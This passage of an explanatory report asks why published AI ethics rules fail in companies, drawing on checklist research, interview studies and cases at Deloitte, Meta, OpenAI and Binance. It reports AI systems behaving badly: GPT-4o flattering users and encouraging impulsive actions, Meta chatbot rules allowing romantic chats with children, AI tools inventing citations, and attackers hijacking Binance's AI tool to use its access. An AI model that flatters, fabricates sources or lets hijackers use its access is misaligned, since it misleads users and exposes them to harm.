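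*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) found the widest gap between recorded and observed compliance. Hospital staff then replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached the teams and revised the process in response to their comments. Observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%. An audit of the old paperwork could not have detected this improvement, because it had already recorded 100% compliance.

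The 2026 figures come from *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026), which used video to check the forms from 212 blood-vessel procedures. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the checks or complete them thoroughly. The company behind the recording system promotes the study on its website and has an obvious interest in showing that paper records are unreliable. However, the other two studies used observers in the room and reached the same conclusion.

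Knowing about a check may not be enough to make people carry it out. In *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, a survey of hospitals in Zhongshan, China, staff scored 76% on a test about the checks before the first cut, but the rate of carrying them out was only 45%. Late night shifts, weak supervision and a poor safety atmosphere were associated with lower rates. If a company's staff skip AI checks, another training course may not help, because the problem may be working conditions or supervision.

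The findings cast doubt on Ontario's near-perfect figures. A hospital that had to publish its compliance could raise its figure by doing more of the checks or, much more easily, by just ticking more boxes. If many teams only ticked the boxes, the study is weak evidence of what the checklist can do when teams use it properly. It is still good evidence of what happens when a government requires a checklist and hospitals report their own compliance, which is closer to the situation of most companies with an AI policy.

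Comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with patients whose teams didn't can make the checklist look more effective than it is. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the form for 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for those patients and rose for those with no form at all. But as Urbach and colleagues point out, many of the patients without a completed checklist were probably in greater danger from the start. A team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death has little time for forms. A company that compares AI projects with complete paperwork to those without it will have the same problem, because unhurried, well-funded projects will tend to have both better records and fewer failures.

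### Checklists for AI fairness

Some companies have produced AI fairness checklists with questions about whom a system could harm and how the team has tested for that harm. These questions are harder to answer than the one on a surgical checklist about whether the patient has had antibiotics.

In 2020 Madaio and three colleagues at Microsoft Research designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. They asked the practitioners how they already dealt with fairness problems, what they wanted from a checklist, what worried them about it, and how they imagined it working in their organisations. The practitioners thought a checklist could turn ad hoc efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of individuals raising fairness issues on their own. They also wanted it to fit the way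 their teams already worked.

Those wishes make sense given what other researchers had found. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) summarises studies in which practitioners felt overwhelmed by fairness tools and checklists, and in which people who tried to introduce fairness practices on their own were hindered or went unrewarded by their organisations. An official checklist could help such an employee request a week of extra testing without having to ask for it as a personal favour, but it wouldn't help much if the manager's bonus still depended on the launch date.

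In a small follow-up study in 2024, Madaio and other colleagues looked at how practitioners adapted the checklist to their own products. A general checklist has to be vague enough to cover both a speech recogniser and a hiring tool, so each team must work out what the items mean for its own product. This could help a team develop a shared vocabulary for fairness, but it was also new work, and it raised the question of who was responsible for it.

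The retailer would have to do the same. A team can almost always answer yes to "Have you tested for unfair treatment?", since somebody has usually tested something. The retailer could replace that question with "Submit 100 refund claims in English and the same 100 in Spanish, and record how many decisions differ." A second person could repeat that test. The retailer would then need to decide how many differences are too many, and it would need a different test for disability or income.

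Madaio and colleagues' studies are good evidence about what practitioners want and what gets in their way, but they didn't measure whether customers of the resulting products were treated more fairly. The surgical research is a reason not to assume they were, because Ontario's hospitals also had a checklist with broad professional support.

### When a checklist helps

A checklist can only help with steps that people would otherwise skip, and only if those steps work. Suppose that giving antibiotics at the right time halves the risk of infection, which is within the range that Haynes and colleagues cite. In their study, the share of patients who got them on time rose from 56% to 83%. That alone would cut infections by about 19%, since (1 − 0.5 × 0.83) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.56) is about 0.81. If a checklist instead raised the share from 95% to 99%, infections would fall by only about 4%. If staff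 filled in the forms better but didn't give antibiotics on time more often, infections wouldn't fall.

For the retailer with a refund assistant, this favours using checklists to catch ordinary omissions. Before each new version goes live, staff could check whether someone remembered to lower the refund limit after a sale. People easily forget such steps, and anyone can verify them in minutes. The fairness of the refund policy is a poor checklist item, because ticking it off could end a discussion that should continue.

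The surgical studies also suggest how a company should introduce a checklist. The people who use it should help adapt it, as they did in 2009 and in Brown and colleagues' hospital. They need time to carry out the steps and managers who do the checks themselves, since Rennie and colleagues found the most senior people cutting corners. The checks should happen while the team can still stop. A fairness review the evening before an advertised launch is too late unless the reviewer has the authority to postpone the launch.

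These conditions are inferred from surgery, and neither the 2009 study nor the Ontario one assigned the checklist at random. A large company could test its own checklist in a randomly chosen half of its product teams. A smaller company can at least judge its checklist by watching staff use it rather than by counting completed forms. The retailer's head of customer service could sit in on a few releases each year and compare the checks staff perform with the ones they tick.

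## Why do principles stall inside organisations?

Watching staff use a checklist shows which steps they skip, but not always why, so researchers have mostly interviewed the people who build AI systems and the specialists companies hire to make those systems fairer or safer. The specialists often describe their colleagues as sympathetic, but the specialists' work still stalls because of launch dates, targets, budgets and the limits of their own authority.

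### What 161 studies found

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. The earliest dates from 2019 and the latest from August 2025. The later studies describe a good deal of progress:

| | Studies up to about 2022 | Studies since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers didn't see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work | Staff outside specialist roles can often explain why these matter |
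| Jobs | Individual volunteers raised problems | Some companies employ ethics specialists, or engineers and designers for responsible AI |
| Fairness testing | Many practitioners did none, and some found bias by accident | Many describe established in-house tests |
| Records | Often missing, with little reward for keeping them | For some staff, part of their performance targets |
| Software tools | Few practitioners knew them | Many use them and adapt them to their own work |

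Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies. Later researchers may have found it easier to recruit from new responsible AI teams, which would exaggerate the change. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They did think the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

The obstacles have lasted, though. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the papers mention companies giving this work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 report that staff lack the necessary expertise or training, and more than 100 find the available guidance and tools too abstract for real projects.

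These figures count papers that mention a problem, not companies that have it. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants each, and interviewees may not know why their own projects went as they did. The sample is also mostly Western. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of papers with American participants (about 80% and 38%), but only nine papers had any from Asia. Most of the studies concerned older predictive systems rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues list the leading AI developers among the companies that need more research. The review is therefore good evidence that these obstacles are common in companies that researchers can access, but weak evidence of how much each one matters.

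### Launch dates

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of how the obstacles work. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150, but many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. They also told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers, so they were likely to hear about some.

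Product managers decide how a team spends its time, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted the ethics specialists only after training the model, when a serious change would mean missing the launch date. Nobody was hostile to one specialist's suggestions, but she recalled the usual answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

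Several interviewees gave examples where the right solution was not to use AI for a feature at all. This advice is especially unwelcome late in a project, when a team may have spent six months building the feature.

The interviewees had better experiences when teams involved them at the design stage. One wondered why teams came to ethics review so late. A plausible reason is that managers who expect trouble from a review delay it, since a late reviewer can realistically ask only for small changes.

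### Missing metrics

Technology companies steer their teams with a few central metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and employees' promotions can depend on them. Companies rarely have such a metric for ethics. One interviewee had been told that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main metrics.

Another had been an intern at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team's job was to find evidence for slowing down parts of the product to reduce harm. To persuade anyone, they had to show that the company would lose more money by carrying on than by slowing down. He never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems weren't designed to produce it. So the company carried on as before, apparently without anyone having to prove that the extra engagement was harmless.

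Engineers had the opposite complaint. When specialists recommended tools for measuring how a model performed for different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Often no legal standard or agreed score existed, but the question was reasonable. The online retailer could test its refund assistant only after somebody had chosen the 1% limit on uncorrected errors, and a specialist without authority can't make that choice for a product team.

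Ali and colleagues warn that trying to measure ethics can leave specialists less time for practices that would help. This risk is greater when they try to measure fairness with a general score than when they measure specific failures, such as wrongly refused refunds.

### Responsibility without authority

Most of the specialists could advise a product team but couldn't require it to do anything. A former ethics worker said sometimes no vice-president would defend a team that was getting in the way of somebody else's launch. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* reports that few companies with published principles define who must build them into daily work.

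The specialists therefore relied on persuasion. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Another identified a team's most influential members and made sure they were in the room when he presented his results. These tactics sometimes worked, but the outcome depended on who was on the team. Specialists put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the others, so the products that most needed review may have received the least.

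Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. The researchers then asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had. The sample is tiny, but a team that product managers haven't heard of can't have much influence on their products.

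Speaking up also carried personal risks. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel its launch, with nothing to protect him afterwards. Many interviewees said people from marginalised groups were more exposed to this kind of pressure. People in these groups often felt a stronger duty to object, and some met more hostility when they did.

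A few interviewees worked at companies that had stopped relying on persuasion and instead required an impact assessment at the start of every product and committee approval for any sensitive use. These interviewees mostly liked the arrangement. But a committee isn't enough by itself. According to Deng and colleagues, bodies that review algorithms are still fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or resources.

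### Reorganisations

Technology companies often reorganise their teams because they believe this keeps them flexible. The intern at the engagement-driven company had three bosses in three months and struggled to find out what earlier colleagues had tried.

Reorganisations are especially damaging to work that depends on personal relationships. Suppose a specialist relies on four people, and each reorganisation has a 30% chance of moving each of them. After two reorganisations, there is about a 6% chance (0.7^8) that all four remain in place. Whole teams tend to move together, so the figure is only illustrative. A written rule that every product needs an assessment should survive a change of manager better than an understanding between two colleagues.

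### Training and abstract guidance

Staff who have the time and permission to test a system may still do it badly. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, people tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. This often fails, because other information, such as a person's job or shopping history, can reveal their sex. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Picking metrics this way can make a model look fair even if it fails most of them.

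Specialists in ethics, law and design often have the reverse problem. They understand the policy but can't turn it into instructions an engineer could follow, and general guidance rarely does this for them. A survey of more than 1,000 executives found that companies struggled to apply published guidelines because the guidelines didn't match the stages of building a system. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage.

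Of these obstacles, lack of training is probably the easiest for a company to fix, and lack of authority the most valuable to fix. A specialist who can delay a launch can get time for tests and a decision on the target score, while training without that power only gives them a clearer idea of what is going wrong. The interviews don't establish this ranking, but it fits the experiments in which teams of AI agents did better after one of them got responsibility for the whole system and the power to change it.

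### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation of why companies keep policies that their daily work doesn't follow. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes an organisation look responsible and modern, which makes it easier to attract money and support.

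The procedures an organisation is expected to follow often conflict with its work, or with one another. If managers enforced them strictly, the work would suffer, and if they inspected closely, they would create a record of their own failures. Organisations usually respond by keeping the formal structure but letting staff work independently of it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and leave staff to sort out problems informally. Their examples included schools that played down measures of achievement and hospitals that tried to ignore their cure rates.

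Ali and colleagues found something very similar almost half a century later. Companies had hired specialists, left "fairness" undefined, measured it poorly and relied on the specialists' diplomacy. But Ali and colleagues used the theory to interpret their interviews, so the similarity is not an independent test of it.

If the explanation were simply bad faith, somebody senior would have to know that the policy was for show. Decoupling requires no such person. Everyone can assume that colleagues are doing their jobs, and Meyer and Rowan describe the resulting confidence as "in no way fraudulent". The theory also makes some more specific predictions:

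- Companies in the same industry will have similar policies and very different practices.
- Outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies will avoid close inspection too, even though they aren't the ones with something to hide.
- Policies will match practice better where results are easy to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to inspect an education.

If the last point is right, the same managers would probably keep the retailer's promise about delivery times more reliably than its promise about fairness. Replacing them would make little difference, though measuring fairness better might help.

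Decoupling can also happen one step later, when staff follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. A team might run every required fairness test without customers being treated any better. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this because its results are hard to measure. The additional specialists, tests and records in Deng and colleagues' review show that practice has moved closer to policy, but the studies mostly asked practitioners about their work and didn't measure what happened to the people affected.

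### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how organisations respond to pressure from a vague law. The US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in a discussion of her 1992 article. Edelman's earlier study of 52 organisations, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, found that the civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. As a result, more organisations adopted formal procedures for treating employees fairly.

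Courts then had to decide whether an employer had discriminated, and a written procedure was easy to cite. Adopting such procedures without any real change in conduct or risk is called symbolic compliance, and Edelman (2016) titled a chapter of her book *Working Law* "Legal Deference to Symbolic Compliance". As Deng and colleagues summarise the pattern, courts treat the procedures as evidence of diligence even when the underlying practices haven't changed.

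Edelman's account covers honest employers as well as those who set up empty procedures in bad faith and hope not to get caught. Honest employers may stop at the procedure because a court has told them it is enough. The court isn't deceiving anyone, but it helps turn "don't discriminate" into "have an anti-discrimination procedure". The account also implies that the same executives would behave differently under a more precise law.

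Deng and colleagues say that something similar may already be happening with AI, as companies set up committees and documentation before anyone knows whether these reduce harm. Their warning rests on an analogy rather than a finding. A procedure adopted for appearances can still be useful, because it gives employees somewhere to take a complaint.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics often call this ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Some evidence supports them. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which organisations adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. In several other studies, staff worried that their own fairness tests were now being done for show.

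Ali and colleagues consider the charge too simple, because specialists did sometimes get products changed. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company could hire specialists for show and still occasionally make the changes they ask for. People who do this work also have a stake in believing that it matters.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a paper on responsible AI, describes an organisation as a collection of groups with different incentives. The communications team might publish a principle to please customers, while the ethics team works hard to keep it and the product team has never read it. In that case, there may be no answer to whether the company as a whole meant what it said.

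Much of the disagreement about ethics washing is over whether it requires an intention to mislead. If it does, critics have to prove that executives meant to mislead, and decoupling offers an innocent explanation for the same facts. Some people apply the term more broadly, to any company that adopts commitments without changing its priorities or practices, even if it is sincere. Intention makes no difference to a customer whom the retailer wrongly refuses a refund, but it does affect the remedy. Penalties for false statements may deter a liar, but they won't give a sincere specialist the power to delay a launch. One reasonable test of intention is whether a company keeps publishing a claim after its own staff tell it the claim is untrue, because decoupling can't then innocently explain the false claim.

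Responsible AI specialists often win budgets by arguing that their work protects the company's reputation and profits, or prepares it for regulation. Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners use the commercial argument, but several studies warn that relying on it too much can turn the work into branding. A specialist who has justified a fairness test as good for the company's reputation will struggle to defend it when customers would never notice the unfairness it detects.

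### Is "gap" the wrong picture?

*The Gaps that Never Were* (Ruster and Davis, 2025) argues that the idea of a gap between principles and practice is misleading because it suggests two fixed and separate things, with a one-way bridge from principle to practice. Ruster and Davis studied three start-ups that were working on both, and found that principles and practices were mixed together and that the companies' values changed over time.

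*The Narrowing of Values* describes a Finnish AI ethics start-up that Moats studied with Sonja Trifuljesko. The start-up began with several principles, chose transparency as the one that would make the others possible, and built a public register of AI systems used by the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam. It had to decide what the register would disclose, and to whom, in consultation with developers, city governments and the public. By the end, "transparency" meant developers reporting information about their own systems. Moats calls this narrowing, and says it need not be conscious or malicious. Each group whose support the project needed had some influence on what the word could mean.

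People who share a goal can also apply the same principle in opposite ways. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems for combating human trafficking, a field where commercial motives explain less because nearly everyone wants to help victims. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation. It assumed that an abuser could be watching the screen, so the chatbot had no accounts, stored no IP addresses and offered a button for leaving quickly. Another participant, an investigator, combined as much data as possible to find victims and said that exploitation overrode the right to privacy. Both protected the data they held, but they disagreed about what privacy required, and a training course on the principle would not have resolved that disagreement.

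Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can disappear. People may not notice it, as when an investigator had almost nothing to say about the risk of racial profiling. They may notice it but give more weight to something else, such as revenue. They may want to act but lack the means, like a developer whose fellowship didn't pay for time with the people his tool would affect. Or they may build a solution that the organisation later abandons, as happened to some tools after staff left. More ethics training will probably help only with the first of these problems.

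The evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of start-ups and 14 interviews. The researchers are surely right that people learn what a principle means partly by applying it, which is close to Mittelstadt's argument that nobody can deduce a working rule from a principle. But the gap remains in simpler cases. If the lender promises that a credit officer reviews every refusal and nobody does, it has broken its promise, however subtle the meaning of "oversight" is.

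Narrowing can also be convenient, because a company that may redefine "transparency" as whatever it already discloses can never fail to be transparent. Moats suggests asking how reversible the narrowing is and whether it responds to outsiders' complaints. Keeping a record can make both easier to judge. When the retailer decides that "fairly" means "in line with our refund policy", it should write down who decided, what they left out and who objected.

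## What do failures at companies with published rules show?

Interviews help explain why staff might not follow a published rule. Well-documented failures can show where the rule stopped working, because lawmakers, journalists and the companies have since released internal letters, standards and explanations. The companies in the four main cases here failed in different ways. Deloitte Australia had sensible rules that its staff didn't properly follow. Meta's internal rules allowed conduct that its public statements implied it would prevent. OpenAI released a model despite its testers' doubts. Thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance hijacked one of the exchange's AI tools.

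### Deloitte Australia's welfare report

Deloitte sells advice on responsible AI. In 2020 its American firm launched a "Trustworthy AI" framework, which Deloitte said would help organisations develop safeguards. The Australian firm offers its clients the same framework. It also had more specific internal rules. It trained staff to check AI output against the original sources and had a policy on telling clients when staff used AI.

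In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to check whether the computer system behind the rules for penalising welfare recipients worked as intended. The work was itself a form of assurance. Deloitte wrote a proposal that set out the risks of using a ChatGPT-based tool and how it would manage them. The department then agreed that Deloitte could use the tool on the department's own servers to analyse the system's code.

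The trouble came from a use of AI that this agreement didn't cover. In a September 2025 letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that just before delivering its report, the team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI tool, for two publishing tasks: shortening a court case summary, and completing and formatting the citations. For the citations, the team supplied a full list of sources and its drafts.

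The report Deloitte delivered cited works that don't exist. In August 2025 a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. The department later released the list with its letters to Deloitte. One nonexistent book appeared on five pages, and its supposed author confirmed that she hadn't written it. The report also gave a real article the wrong title and cited it to support a point about software design, although the article argued against overly strict conditions on welfare. Deloitte then found more errors, including some in the court summary.

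Deloitte has given two accounts of which control failed. In the September letter it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output, as their training required, but had missed some errors. In an apology six weeks later, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first account describes a review that was too weak, and the second describes one that wasn't carried out as designed. Both could be partly true, for example if somebody skimmed the footnotes. In either case, the control existed on paper and failed in practice. Deloitte also acknowledged to the department that staff had not followed its policy on telling the client.

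Checking the citations would have taken little time. At three minutes per reference, a report with 140 references takes seven hours to check. The team already had a complete source list, so a simple program could have made this faster by flagging every citation in the finished report that wasn't on the list. The team may have skipped these checks because formatting footnotes seemed like clerical work. The task was riskier than it looked because a language model can change the content of whatever it formats.

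In its first explanation, Deloitte also wrongly told the finance department that it had informed its client what had caused the mistakes. The client's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had apologised for poor citations but had never mentioned AI. Deloitte later admitted this, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a full review, and the firm issued a corrected report in late September. It repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, and a department spokesperson confirmed the refund to CFO Dive. The partner in charge is leaving. In the accompanying letter, Deloitte wrote that the methodology now recorded the AI use the department had approved, but did not mention adding the use that had caused the errors.

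Deloitte maintains that the corrections don't affect its findings. Christopher Rudge, the academic who exposed the false sources, objected that replacing invented references with new ones doesn't clearly show that the original claims rested on evidence. His objection is a good one, because a source found after a conclusion was written may support it but can't have been the reason for it.

The Australian government has also changed its standard contracts. Department of Finance templates now let an agency either forbid suppliers to use AI or approve particular systems. A supplier with approval must check the quality of the output and keep detailed records of how it used AI. The department's notice doesn't mention Deloitte, but these terms cover most of what went wrong.

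### A similar failure in Western Australia

In October 2026 the Western Australian government asked Deloitte to speed up a refund for another report (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). The state had paid A$166,000 for a study of the costs and benefits of merging three universities, and the study contained AI-generated references to sources that don't exist. Deloitte first called these minor errors. *Guardian Australia* then found arithmetic errors, including two costs that came to A$659 million but appeared in the report as A$399 million. The government said it had been told that the errors didn't change the findings, and Deloitte is to correct and reissue the report. In November, Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026) reported that the state had suspended the firm, but gave this only one sentence and no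 details.

This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. A client who reads such a disclosure knows to be careful, but somebody still has to look up the references. A company that responded to the first case only by requiring staff to declare their AI use would not have prevented the second.

The state government lists the study as a 2025 report, so Deloitte's team may have written it before the firm changed anything. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the firm had learned nothing.

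Other firms and countries have had the same problem. Deloitte Canada admitted that AI had caused false citations in a C$1.6 million report on health workers for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. The province changed its contract templates ten days after The Independent revealed the false citations. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) reports that KPMG withdrew a report praising AI because the report appeared to contain many AI errors.

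### Meta's internal chatbot rules

Meta published five "pillars" of responsible AI in 2021, including safety and accountability. Staff and contractors who built and trained its chatbots used an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", to decide which replies were acceptable.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, generate false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people (Dawn's version of the story, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). Global News, drawing on the same story, reported that the document recorded approval from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist.

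Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the passages about children an error. It had removed them after Reuters asked about them, shortly before the story appeared. Meta's best defence, that the document set the limits of what was acceptable and didn't describe the replies the company wanted, makes little difference to a child who receives one of the replies it allowed.

The failed control was the approval of the rules. Reviewers can easily miss a sentence in a 200-page document, so Meta's explanation could be true. But Senator Markey's office points out in a letter that the standards repeatedly included examples of chatbots talking to children, which makes a single slip less likely. Meta bans only children under 13 and lets teenagers have accounts, which weakens the office's other argument, that the examples conflict with Meta's ban on children.

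An approved bad rule also undermines every later check. A contractor who followed the standards would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable. If Meta had measured how often its chatbots complied with the standards, a harmful chatbot could have scored 100%. Deloitte's staff could have prevented the failure there by following the rules more carefully, but that wouldn't have helped at Meta.

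Another senator, Hawley (2025), asked Meta for every draft of the standards, its instructions for enforcing them and a list of known gaps (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). He also asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force. The answers would help show whether the rules were a drafting mistake or a deliberate choice. Two weeks after the Reuters story, Meta told the news site TechCrunch that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers. This rule is more specific than anything in the five pillars, but outsiders would have to test the chatbots to see whether it works.

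### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version included a rule against sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them just to please them.

That April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it praised bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

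OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this signal weakened the one that had limited flattery.

OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, mostly in tone and style. They didn't specifically report flattery, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague concerns.

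Two controls were weak. OpenAI had no test for flattery, which is surprising because its own published document prohibited it. The user trial couldn't fill the gap because it partly measured whether people liked the answers. People tend to prefer flattering answers, so a more flattering model could have done better in the trial.

The second was that the testers' doubts didn't count as a reason to stop. The specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem when engineers asked them for a score, since people who raise a concern without a number usually lose out to people who have one.

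OpenAI's decision was easier to criticise afterwards than at the time, though. Testers probably have small doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. A reasonable compromise is to delay a launch for a few days when a tester has a vague doubt, while somebody works out how to test it. In this case, a tester could have given both versions 100 poor business plans and counted how often each one praised them.

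OpenAI's response addressed both weaknesses. It promised to include flattery in its launch tests, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when test metrics looked good, and to invite some users to try updates early. When it introduced GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. These figures come from the company's own test, but they show that OpenAI had started to measure the behaviour. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a tester's doubts would now stop a launch.

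### The theft from Binance

Binance's best-known promise to its customers was about their money, not AI. It set up an emergency fund in 2018 to cover losses in extreme cases and topped it up to $1 billion in 2022.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, more than six times that amount. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months. Futurism reported in November that they had held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

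The tool was one of Binance's own. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element of the hack and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

An intruder who hijacks an AI tool gains whatever access its owner has given it, as in the six cyber security agencies' example of the purchasing agent.

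The most important control here is therefore the limit on what the tool could access. It is less clear whether Binance gave the tool more access than it needed, or whether the tool needed that access and Binance lacked a second check on the most sensitive actions. A company could address the first problem by reducing the tool's permissions, and the second by requiring approval from a person or a separate system that the tool can't influence. Training staff to recognise fake job interviews would also help, but a company with thousands of employees should assume that someone will eventually be fooled.

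Segal's point also limits what the case can show about AI, because attackers have stolen from exchanges without hijacking AI tools, and these attackers might have found another way in. An investigation by the victim is also biased, since a company would rather blame a theft on patient professionals than on its own poor settings.

### Did the rules fail in the same way?

| Case | Was there a rule? | What failed | What might have caught it |
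|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Yes, to check AI output and tell the client | Staff didn't carry out the checks properly | Comparing the citations with the source list |
| Meta | Yes, but it allowed the harm | Several departments approved it | Comparing internal rules with public promises |
| OpenAI | Yes, against flattery | The launch tests didn't cover flattery, and doubts couldn't stop the launch | A flattery test with a pass mark |
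| Binance | Probably, though it's unclear which rules covered the tool | Attackers could use a trusted tool's access | Having testers take over the tool and see what they can reach |

None of these companies clearly lacked a rule. In at least two cases the written rule was good enough, so a better statement of principles would have changed nothing. Meta did need to rewrite its rule, but that rule was internal, so people who read only its public principles couldn't have known it needed rewriting.

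The differences matter because a check that catches one kind of failure can miss another. An auditor who asked whether staff followed the company's rules could have caught Deloitte's problem but might have found nothing wrong at Meta. To catch Meta's problem, someone had to read the internal rule and ask whether the company would be willing to publish it. Any business could easily apply this test to its own instructions for an AI system.

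The label "a control that was never tested" probably fits Deloitte best. In its letters, the firm described training, policies and reviews but didn't mention any test of whether reviewers catch false citations. It could have tested them by adding a few citations of invented books to a draft, as airports insert fake weapons into X-rays. OpenAI did run tests, and they worked as designed, but they didn't measure the behaviour that went wrong.

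Outsiders raised the alarm in the first three cases: an academic in Deloitte's, a news agency in Meta's and ordinary users in OpenAI's. Each company could have found the problem first with a few days' work and existing technology, but it needed someone whose job was to look.

These explanations rely heavily on accounts from the companies, which have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Deloitte wrote that its processes were not followed "on this occasion", and Meta called its passages an error. Both descriptions imply a single lapse in a system that normally works. They may be accurate, but an outsider would need to see the companies' other reports and standards to judge.

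### Why incidents can't show how common failure is

Deloitte works in more than 150 countries and territories and presumably delivers many thousands of reports a year. Three of them, for governments in Canberra, Perth and Newfoundland, became public scandals over false citations. These scandals don't show how common the problem is. The failure rate would be tiny if those were the only bad reports, but it could be much higher if clients haven't checked the rest.

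The number of scandals can even rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one consultancy writes 1,000 public reports, 1% of which contain invented sources, and readers notice half of the bad ones, causing five scandals. A second writes 1,000 confidential reports, 10% of which contain invented sources, but clients notice only 1% of the bad ones. It will have one scandal, despite producing ten times as many bad reports.

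Failures are more visible when the client is a public body. Australians could read Deloitte's letters because freedom of information law requires government departments to release many documents. A private client that finds an invented source can ask for a refund privately, and both sides have good reasons not to publicize it.

The number of reported cases also depends on how many people check. After the first Deloitte case, more readers had reason to look up footnotes in consultants' reports, and the Western Australian errors were first reported in a Reddit post. A rise in reported cases could mean that firms are making more mistakes, that more people are checking, or both.

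These cases also leave out successes. If a reviewer at Deloitte removed a reference to an invented book from a draft last week, or a tester at OpenAI stopped a bad update, it probably didn't make the news. Because the companies here all had published rules, we can't tell from their failures whether such rules reduce the risk. Companies without published rules may fail more often but face less embarrassment when they do.

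## What does a certificate or an audit prove?

After a public failure, a company can promise that its controls now work, but its customers can rarely check that themselves. An outside certifier or auditor can check some of it for them. The retailer with the refund assistant, for example, could seek a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. An accredited certificate is decent evidence that a company has an organised way of managing its AI. It is much weaker evidence that any particular system is safe, and there appear to be no studies of whether certified companies' AI causes less harm.

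### How certification works

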